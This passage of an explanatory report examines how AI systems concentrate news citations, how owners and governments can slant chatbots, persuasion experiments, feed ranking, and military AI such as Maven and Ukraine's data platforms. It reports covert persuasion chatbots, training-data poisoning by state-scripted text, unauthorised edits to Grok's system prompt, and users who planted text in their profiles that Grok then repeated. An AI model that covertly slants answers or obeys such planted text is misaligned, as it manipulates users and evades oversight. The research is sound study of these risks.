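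The comparison is the ratio of the index for citations to the index for traffic. Suppose four outlets have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a country's news traffic, but 60, 25, 10 and 5 per cent of an AI system's news citations. The index is 3,000 for traffic and 4,350 for citations, so citations are 1.45 times as concentrated. If one company owns both the largest and the smallest outlet, the index rises to 3,800 for traffic and 4,950 for citations, and the ratio falls to 1.30. Grouping outlets by owner can lower the ratio because the traffic was already more concentrated than it appeared when measured by outlet.

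The table gives the median ratio across countries for the five systems with the most data. A ratio above 1 means citations are more concentrated than traffic.

| AI system | Ratio by outlet | Ratio by owner | Countries with a ratio above 1, by outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 59 of 76 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 61 of 76 |
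| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 51 of 76 |

A smaller set of real conversations gave ratios by outlet of 1.60 to 1.76 for GPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity, with wide margins of error.

The outlet that AI systems cited most was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries, so these systems do not simply favour the outlet that already leads. The ratios by owner were also higher where ownership was less concentrated. If audiences come to follow citations, the countries with the most competitive news markets may see the largest proportional change.

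These ratios rest on imperfect data. Most of the citations come from Ahrefs, a company whose test questions are secret and lean towards English and the United States. An AI answer cites only a few sources, so some extra concentration may be unavoidable. Carragher and Carley also counted every link equally, wherever it appeared in the answer, and they knew the owners of only 1,653 of the 4,584 outlets with citation data. Most importantly, the data measure citations rather than visits, and snapshots cannot show whether visits follow citations. Carragher and Carley reasonably present their AI findings as hypotheses for longer studies to test.

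### State-controlled news

When people wrote to AI systems in their country's national language, the systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. Most of this gap arose because the systems cited the commercial outlets at only 0.61 times their share of traffic, while they cited state outlets at 1.01 times theirs.

The result comes mainly from Russia and China, which supplied 1,726 of the 2,961 citations. Questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state outlets as questions in English, and questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state outlets as questions in English. When every country is weighted equally, the estimate is too imprecise to show any preference. Even so, a government that publishes a lot in its own language may gain influence over answers from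 foreign AI systems without building a leading model.

### A merger as a yardstick

On 6 October 2026, Paramount Skydance acquired Warner Bros. Discovery for more than $110 billion, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. Twelve state attorneys general had challenged the deal. Carragher and Carley calculate that combining the two groups' outlets raises US news concentration, as they measure it, by 9.9%.

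They compare this with a scenario in which all unpaid search traffic passes through Google AI Overviews and readers visit outlets in proportion to how often the overviews cite them. Concentration would then rise by 26.3% in the median country and by 33.3% in the US, about 3.4 times the increase from the merger.

The 33.3% figure is for an extreme case and is not a forecast. Overviews appeared on only 42% of searches in the field experiment, and most clicks still went to ordinary results. A partial shift would have a less than proportional effect because the index squares market shares, so a mixture of two audiences is never more concentrated than the weighted average of their concentrations. If 42% of search traffic went through overviews and the other assumptions held, concentration would rise by at most 14%, and possibly by less than the merger's 9.9%.

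A merger gives one owner control over two newsrooms, while AI Overviews affect which newsrooms people find. An index of audience concentration among publishers leaves out Google. If every search passed through AI Overviews, Google would choose the sources for every answer, even if it cited publishers equally.

### Could chatbots widen the choice?

Some evidence suggests that AI answers help smaller websites. Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. The thousand most popular websites supplied 37.8% of the sources in ordinary search, 36.5% in AI Overviews and 27.9% in Gemini. The gap was wider for the top source alone, with shares of 52.7%, 40.0% and 32.6% respectively. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that more than 40% of the links in AI Overviews came from outside the top 100 ordinary results,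 where hardly anyone would have seen them.

The two findings are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. Carragher and Carley compare AI citations with visits, among news outlets only, while Grossman and colleagues compare them with search results, across all kinds of websites. An AI system could cite many obscure websites about coffee makers and still rely on a few large outlets for politics. There is a hint of this in the queries about politicians, where AI Overviews cited the New York Times, Politico and AP News more often than ordinary search did.

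A reader can also consult several AI systems. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 366,000 citations from conversations in spring 2025, 9% of them to news sources. Twenty outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% for Google's and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations, but a person who took equal numbers of news citations from all three companies would have got about 8% of them from Reuters. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) also found that OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews shared only 24% of their hundred most-cited websites.

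Using several AI systems widens the choice of news outlets, but by less than the number of systems suggests. Carragher and Carley found a correlation of 0.65 between two systems' rankings of news outlets. The expected correlation would be about 0.26 if the rankings were similar only because both systems tended to cite popular outlets. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI systems also relied on a small set of shared sources when comparing niche products.

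Readers may not demand more variety either. In 1,534 direct comparisons between answers, Yang found no significant link between people's preferences and the political leaning or quality of the news outlets cited. More than half of web visits to chatbots still go to ChatGPT, so probably few people check the same story with several systems.

A small outlet that gets a citation also needs the reader to click on it. In 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4%, a little under half of the chatbot users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That share seems high given how rarely people clicked on links inside Google's overviews, and people may overestimate how often they click. Chatbots can still widen what people read in other ways. About a third of those who use them for news say they do so partly to translate it into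 their preferred language.

The studies differ on which AI systems concentrate news citations most. Yang found that OpenAI's citations were the most unequal and Google's the least, but in the later data Gemini's are the most concentrated and ChatGPT's are among the least. The studies use different measures, and some of Gemini's concentration may arise because large publishers block it. The systems also change, and a developer can redirect readers' attention by updating its system without any publisher's consent.

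### Newsrooms that depend on AI suppliers

AI companies also supply tools that journalists use to produce the news. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that news organisations make extensive use of AI products and infrastructure from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In a survey reported in Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc*, half of publishers used AI only for internal work, and 38% also used it to create content. Forbes said it had brought AI into its internal work mainly through Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

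Publishers already relied on technology companies to reach readers and sell advertising. *FAccT-Checked*, a review of 209 sources (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), argues that AI makes publishers depend on them to produce news as well. Newsrooms that use a supplier's tools can give it data to improve those tools, and the supplier may then take over work that publishers used to do. Small newsrooms are the most exposed because they lack the money and staff to negotiate or to build their own tools. The review does not measure how much data suppliers gain this way.

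How much power this gives a supplier depends on how hard it is for the newsroom to switch to another. A newspaper that uses a chatbot to summarise interviews can switch easily, but one that has built its publishing system around one company's models would find it harder, and may hesitate to investigate that company. Sorrentino and colleagues report that publishers already find it difficult to challenge the companies they depend on for readers and revenue.

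Governments might also pressure news organizations through their technology suppliers. CJR's *Are Tech Companies Allies or Threats to Press Freedom?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the US government asks Apple and Google to remove the BBC's apps, and questions whether companies that depend heavily on government contracts would refuse. Newsrooms are already forming ties with such companies. Fox News, for example, has a partnership with Palantir, whose technology US immigration agents use to find people for deportation. Large publishers can still fight back in court, as the New York Times has by suing Perplexity, but few local newspapers could afford to.

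## How much can the owner of an AI system change what people believe?

The owner of an AI system can influence the public indirectly by choosing which newsrooms it cites. The owner can also try to change people's minds directly, and frontier models are now better at this than champion debaters. But the large effects come from conversations in which the AI argues a case for about 15 minutes. When researchers slipped arguments into everyday chats for eight weeks, people's opinions barely changed.

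An AI system can change people's beliefs in four main ways, which differ in who controls them and how easily an outsider would notice them.

| Route | Who controls it | Could an outsider detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion in conversation | Whoever writes the AI's instructions, such as a political campaign, within limits set by the developer | Easily, if users share their conversations |
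| Covert slant in answers | The developer, and anyone who can fill the training data with their own material | Partly, by putting the same questions to different models, versions and languages |
| Ranking of a social feed | The platform's owner | Only by comparing many people's feeds |
| Refusal or omission | The developer, sometimes under government pressure | Refusals easily, omissions only by comparison with other sources |

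### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Either an AI or a human tried to persuade them during the chat, and the researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

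The AI moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control chat did, and by more than any group of human persuaders did. The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
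| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, coached | Eight more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

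The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3p over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

The AI seems to be more persuasive because it writes more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental groups. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. Whether an AI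 persuades people with true claims therefore depends mostly on the company that builds it and the customer that instructs it.

Some owners also have more persuasive models than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

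### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

An owner who wanted to influence users in secret would have to work the persuasion into ordinary conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this method by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

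Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. The 21 points cannot be compared directly with the 13 in the debating experiments, because the 13 measures movement along a 100-point scale rather than the share of people on each side of a question.

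The two studies are compatible because a person has to receive an argument before accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two steps. Hackenburg and colleagues measured acceptance among paid participants who had already agreed to a long conversation. The covert group probably received few arguments, because most everyday chats aren't about economic policy.

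Secrecy itself probably didn't weaken the effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. But forbidding the AI to use evidence cut the share of believers who ended up doubting the theory from 16.5% to 5.7%. A covert persuader may also have to hold back evidence, since a stream of facts about tariffs would look odd in a chat about dinner.

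Suppose an owner has a billion users, half of whom oppose a policy, and can change only the opponents' minds. If covert argument persuades 1% of them, 5 million people change sides. An open conversation persuades 21% of those who take part, so if 2% of opponents took part, 2.1 million would change sides. Open conversation would persuade more people than covert argument only if more than about 5% of opponents took part.

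So the covert route may matter more for the largest owners even though it is far weaker per person. But the 1% figure is unreliable to multiply by a billion, because it comes from one policy and one chatbot, and the true effect may be close to zero. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. That is a fair conclusion for typical users, but less so for people who raise the subject themselves by asking a chatbot for political advice.

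### What happened when xAI changed Grok

The best-documented cases of a developer changing a chatbot's politics involve Grok, which answers questions on the social network X. Elon Musk controls both Grok and X. Most of the changes were to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got a reply about South African farmers. The replies stopped within hours. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said someone had bypassed its code review and made an "unauthorized modification" telling Grok to give a specific response on a political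 topic. The company promised extra checks. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. This time it also published Grok's system prompts.

That summer, Musk and xAI made official changes to Grok. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). In July xAI told Grok to assume that some media information was biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

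To measure the overall effect, the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to a passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. But about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, so Musk could not simply make Grok's answers match his own opinions.

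Musk has also struggled to prevent embarrassing behaviour by Grok. An instruction to be "politically incorrect" helped move its answers to the right, but some interventions produced offensive statements that xAI later rolled back, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. In one episode, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages. Users also found that Grok 4, released that July, searched for Musk's posts before answering political questions. AI News' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that xAI appears to have removed this behaviour without announcing it.

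Months later, Grok ranked Musk above Isaac Newton and Jesus Christ, and Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had deliberately provoked such answers. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* describes a later case in which users did manipulate Grok. They wrote violent and defamatory statements about Musk in their profiles and asked Grok to repeat them, which it did. An owner has more control over a chatbot than its users do, but users can still influence what it says.

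Outsiders noticed the crude changes at once. They could measure the subtler shift to the right because they had the old instructions and could rerun them. A developer that altered a model's training instead would leave no such record. These tests are good evidence that an owner can slant a chatbot, but they did not measure whether the slant changed what Grok's users believe.

### Slant that no developer ordered

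A government can influence a chatbot without owning it. Carragher and Carley found that AI systems favour state-controlled news in some languages, building on earlier work by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026). That earlier paper, *State media control influences large language models*, compares answers about 37 countries. At least 70% of the speakers of each country's main language live in that country, so its press probably supplies much of the text from which a model learns the language. The researchers asked OpenAI and Anthropic models the same political questions in English and in the local language. In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government.

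This is a correlation, and other differences between countries could explain it. Waight and colleagues therefore traced the process in China:

1. **The text gets in.** They looked for material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated in a large public collection of training text. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would miss most of them.
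2. **The text changes the model.** They gave a small open-weight model extra training on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model almost 80% of the time.
3. **Commercial models show the same pattern.** Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China, without knowing which language had produced which. They judged the answer from the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50%, as chance would predict.

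The result of the third step held for questions from real users, and the researchers replicated it on newer models. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they train their models, but together the three steps make a convincing case. Developers could hide the difference by translating every question into English first, but this would not remove its cause.

Slant can also come from the user. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a Princeton research centre, reports a test run just before the November 2026 midterm elections. In it, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same questions with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a tiny shift. This slant came from what the answers emphasised, not from their sources or tone. When asked for voting advice,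 ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers. The results are preliminary.

Most outside audits would miss this kind of slant, because they query models through a programming interface without a user's personal history. An owner that slanted answers only for selected users would be even harder to catch.

### Refusing to make a case

A developer can also decide which arguments its model will not make. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). Most models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories. But GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory, and other models became much worse at promoting one when they were instructed to provide only accurate information.

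Few people would object to that refusal, but a developer could apply the same control to an ordinary political question. If two campaigns rent the same model and it declines to defend one campaign's tax plan, that campaign loses a persuader better than any it could hire. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could gain influence this way even if everyone had equal access to their models.

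Governments can use refusals too. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that models' guardrails, the rules about what they will not discuss, reproduce authoritarian control of information. Users can see a refusal and try another model, but an answer that leaves out a scandal looks complete. The persuasion experiments reveal little about the effect of such omissions because they measure the effect of what an AI says.

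### Ranking a feed

Feed ranking reaches people who never ask an AI anything, and an owner can change it for everyone at once. The largest experiments gave mixed results. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. After three months, they had spent less time on the platforms and seen different posts, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed.

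In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users of X to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but did not change which party they identified with. Switching it off had no comparable effect, apparently because people had followed conservative activists while it was on and kept following them afterwards. This may help explain the Meta result, since removing an algorithm does not undo the habits people formed while using it.

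For ten days during the 2024 campaign, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people without needing the platform's cooperation. They showed participants more or fewer posts hostile to the other party, and participants' feelings towards that party moved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Outsiders can use this method to test a ranking's effects, but not to learn why the owner chose it.

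These shifts are small, but the experiments compared general ways of ranking posts. None tested a feed whose owner used it to promote one candidate or one side of an issue, which might move opinion further.

### From changed minds to political control

If AI persuasion worked as well in politics as it does in experiments, campaigns and intelligence agencies should already be getting results from it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that they are. This gives some reason to doubt that the experimental results carry over to politics, although covert persuasion would leave little evidence.

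One reason for the gap is that effects fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. An owner could repeat its arguments every day, but Velez and colleagues tested eight weeks of repetition and found that it achieved very little.

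Opponents can also respond to what an AI tells people. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory. Rival chatbots make such corrections more likely, if people use those chatbots. The owner whose political interventions are best documented also had the least persuasive models in the comparison by Chen, Kalla and Le.

People are somewhat harder to persuade once they suspect bias. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, a warning that ChatGPT might be biased cut the persuasive effect of a short conversation by 28%. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also supports teaching people about the risk. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain saw outreach openly meant to persuade them as less acceptable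 and more of a threat to their freedom.

Small effects could still decide a close election. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in experiments before recent elections, about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles changed how they said they would vote after talking to a partisan chatbot. These were again open conversations, and David Rand, one of the researchers, cautioned that people may not vote the way they say they will.

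Covert slant would probably move far fewer people. CITP Blog cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information. Suppose 40% of voters use one company's chatbot for election information, half of them oppose the company's preferred candidate, and covert argument persuades 1% of those opponents to switch. Then 0.2% of all voters switch. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin shifts by 0.4 points, or 20,000 votes in an election with 5 million voters. At 8% usage, it shifts by 4,000 votes. Both figures depend on the generous assumptions that people change candidates as readily as they change their view of an economic policy, and that no rival company pushes the other way.

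An owner could therefore tip a very close race but could not choose the winner of most elections. It would also risk getting caught, since it would have to slant millions of conversations. The Princeton researchers detected a shift of about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale with only 160 volunteers, but they could compare each user's answers with memory on and off. If a company slanted every answer in the same direction, researchers would have to compare its model with older versions or with rivals' models, and then show that the difference was a bias and not an improvement.

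## Do data and software give the first military adopters a lasting advantage?

AI has already changed how armies fight. In the 2026 war with Iran, an AI system helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Armies that adopt such systems early gain recent combat data and soldiers who know how to use it, neither of which latecomers can easily buy. So far this has not given anyone lasting control. Battlefield data goes out of date, cheap drone technology spreads fast, and America's monopoly on nuclear weapons, the clearest past case of a military lead, ended after four years. People who expect AI to create a permanent lead mostly have in mind systems far more capable than any army uses now.

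### How a weapon improves through use

A data-driven weapon is a weapon or targeting system whose performance depends on models trained on sensor, intelligence or battlefield data. It improves through a military version of the data feedback loop:

1. Sensors record the battlefield. Ukraine has more than 9,000 drones in the air, which collect terabytes of footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. A rival can buy the same cameras, but it cannot buy years of footage of a particular enemy's vehicles, decoys and jamming.
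2. People or models label the recordings, for example by marking each tank in a frame. One drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning data, along with training, always costs the most time and money. A rich rival can pay for this work.
3. Developers retrain the model. They need chips and engineers, which are mostly for sale. Secret data is harder, because the Pentagon cannot train models on it in commercial data centres and is short of secure ones.
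4. The army fields the new version. This depends on habits that no supplier sells. Russia has data systems too, but analysts told Euromaidan Press that they are a patchwork, mostly at higher headquarters and out of reach of ordinary soldiers.
5. Soldiers use the new version, which shows where it fails and produces more recordings. Meanwhile the enemy adapts, so the old recordings become less useful.

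How long a head start lasts depends on how quickly data ages. Suppose footage loses half its value every six months. A rival that starts from nothing, but collects as much each month as a long-established leader, will have a share of the leader's useful stock equal to

1 − 2^(−t/6)

after t months. That is 50% after six months and 75% after a year. A rival that collects only a tenth as much never gets past 10%. The six-month figure is invented, but for any rate of ageing, an early start matters less than collecting the most data now. An army that stops fighting also loses its advantage at the same rate. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, accordingly sees Ukraine's advantage in its constant updating, and not just in the size of its archive.

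### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main AI system began in April 2017 as Project Maven, an effort to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the original technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. So the first supplier didn't keep its position, but it left by choice while the system was still small.

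Maven now combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. Models trained on millions of labelled images draw yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another tool suggests which weapon to use against each target. Palantir says humans remain responsible for choosing and approving targets.

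The gain in speed is large, if the reported figures are right. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly uses about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person unit in the Iraq war that began in 2003. The 13,000 strikes in the Iran war averaged about 340 a day. These figures measure output, but not how often Maven identified a target correctly or how carefully people checked targets at that pace.

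The number of Maven users has also grown quickly. Harper reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put it at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users in March, so Mazol may have been counting everyone with access. In the last step of the loop, troops rework the process after they receive new algorithms, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

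Stanley also said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Pentagon is now extending it to logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting, ExecutiveGov reports. This wider role probably creates stronger lock-in than the targeting models do, because each system Maven replaces leaves the Pentagon with one fewer to fall back on, and a rival supplier would have to reconnect all the data sources and retrain tens of thousands of people.

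The companies that make frontier models are easier to replace. The Pentagon's general AI portal offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude, and it has continued to spread despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over conditions of use. In this case, the company that connects the data seems to be more secure than the company with the best model.

### Palantir's place in the budget

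Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg told Pentagon leaders on 9 March 2026 to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan, so it no longer competes for money each year as an experiment. Congress still has to approve the spending. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in May 2025. The Army separately combined 75 existing Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

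The Pentagon may spend more on Palantir. Federal News Network's *Pentagon wants to spend millions on Palantir with few details* describes a draft memo of 4 August 2026 in which Feinberg instructed officials to spend up to $244 million on the company's services by the end of March 2027. He also told the armed forces to find ways to fund further work until December 2028. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the memo alarming because Feinberg appeared to intend to award a contract without competition and did not mention the rules that require competition. A Pentagon official replied that the department routinely issues such planning memos for many companies.

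The official did not immediately say how many other memos there were or which companies they covered, details that could support that reply. It is also unclear whether any of the money is for Maven, since Feinberg named no programme and praised Palantir's work on delays in making and maintaining munitions. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, nonetheless read the memo as a next step for programmes like Maven. If Palantir does win munitions production work without competition, its hold on the Pentagon will extend well beyond targeting.

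### Ukraine lends its data but keeps it

Ukraine's armed forces use DELTA, a battle-management system that combines drone video and other reports into a shared picture of the front. DELTA supplies most of the data for Avengers AI Labs, a government platform with 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry, drones and other targets. Private companies could hardly build a comparable dataset, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

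On 12 March 2026, the Ukrainian government announced that allies could use this data to train their own models. The law firm Asters sets out the terms in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. Approved companies get a non-exclusive licence to train and test models on the platform, but they may not copy or extract the footage. The licence is free for Ukrainian companies. Ukraine excludes companies that have ties to Russia or are under sanctions. Foreign defence ministries can join by agreement.

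Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). In August, Britain became the first foreign country to get access to Avengers AI Labs itself. It has invited up to a dozen companies to submit proposals (Livingstone, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and releases it after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The delay also means partners train on older footage than Ukraine does, so Ukraine can share its data and stay ahead.

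In return, Britain offers help from its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. The partnership's first product uses buried fibre-optic cables to detect intruders, including protesters, at a British defence site. Ukraine also hopes to keep its allies' interest and funding in the fifth year of the war, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. Ukraine's data gives it bargaining power even though it has no leading AI model.

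Ukraine runs a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, for training models to intercept enemy drones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using it by June 2026. Palantir supplies the underlying software, according to an earlier ministry announcement, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The same American company therefore supplies two armies with software for improving weapons, although this does not mean that it may use Ukraine's data elsewhere.

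### What AI has changed at the front

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that drones that steer themselves over the last stretch hit their targets about 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for manually controlled drones. Self-steering drones can stay on course over that stretch even if jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. At these rates, a hit takes fewer than 1.5 self-steering drones on average, compared with 5 to 10 manually controlled ones.

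The equipment is also cheap. One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Suppose a $500 drone hits its target 15% of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300 on average. A $75 module that raised the hit rate to 75% would cut that to about $770. Savings like these give every army a strong reason to copy the technology.

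Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5% of its total, and a CSIS researcher estimated that it wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In September 2026, officials said that hits with AI guidance had grown tenfold since January. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* also describes a trial in which drones had to lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of seven companies passed by succeeding in at least two of three attempts, so none of the six has much of a lead.

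It is harder to say how much of this progress came from Ukraine's unusual data. The ministry reports that a model trained on the Avengers dataset processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. The detection rate is difficult to judge without a false-alarm rate. Another Ukrainian recognition system, ZIR, was built with publicly available training data. Nobody has published a comparison of allied models trained with and without Ukraine's footage, so the benefit of sharing it is plausible but unmeasured.

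Combat data probably matters most for telling real vehicles from decoys, recognising new equipment and working at night. CSIS found that recognition models need continuous updates because the enemy keeps changing how it hides. Even with new data, an army needs engineers who know which problem they are solving, because a model that spots a large attack drone far away is of little use for tracking a small one 200 metres away.

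Ukraine has not kept a steady lead over Russia either. In May 2026, the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* said Ukraine had "re-secured" an overall drone advantage, which implies that it had lost one. Russia has also stopped prioritising a single, comprehensive automated command system and is moving step by step towards software that its troops need, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026).

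### The United States copies an organisation

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to supply drones and robots across the armed forces. The last new American command of this kind was Space Command in 2019. Hegseth argued that the lesson from Ukraine was the importance of being able to adapt, not the value of any one drone, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

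The command does not exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president could create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and Congress might have to pass a law to give it the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command in its defence bill. In a memo issued on the day of the announcement, Hegseth set a target date of 1 October 2027 to establish the command.

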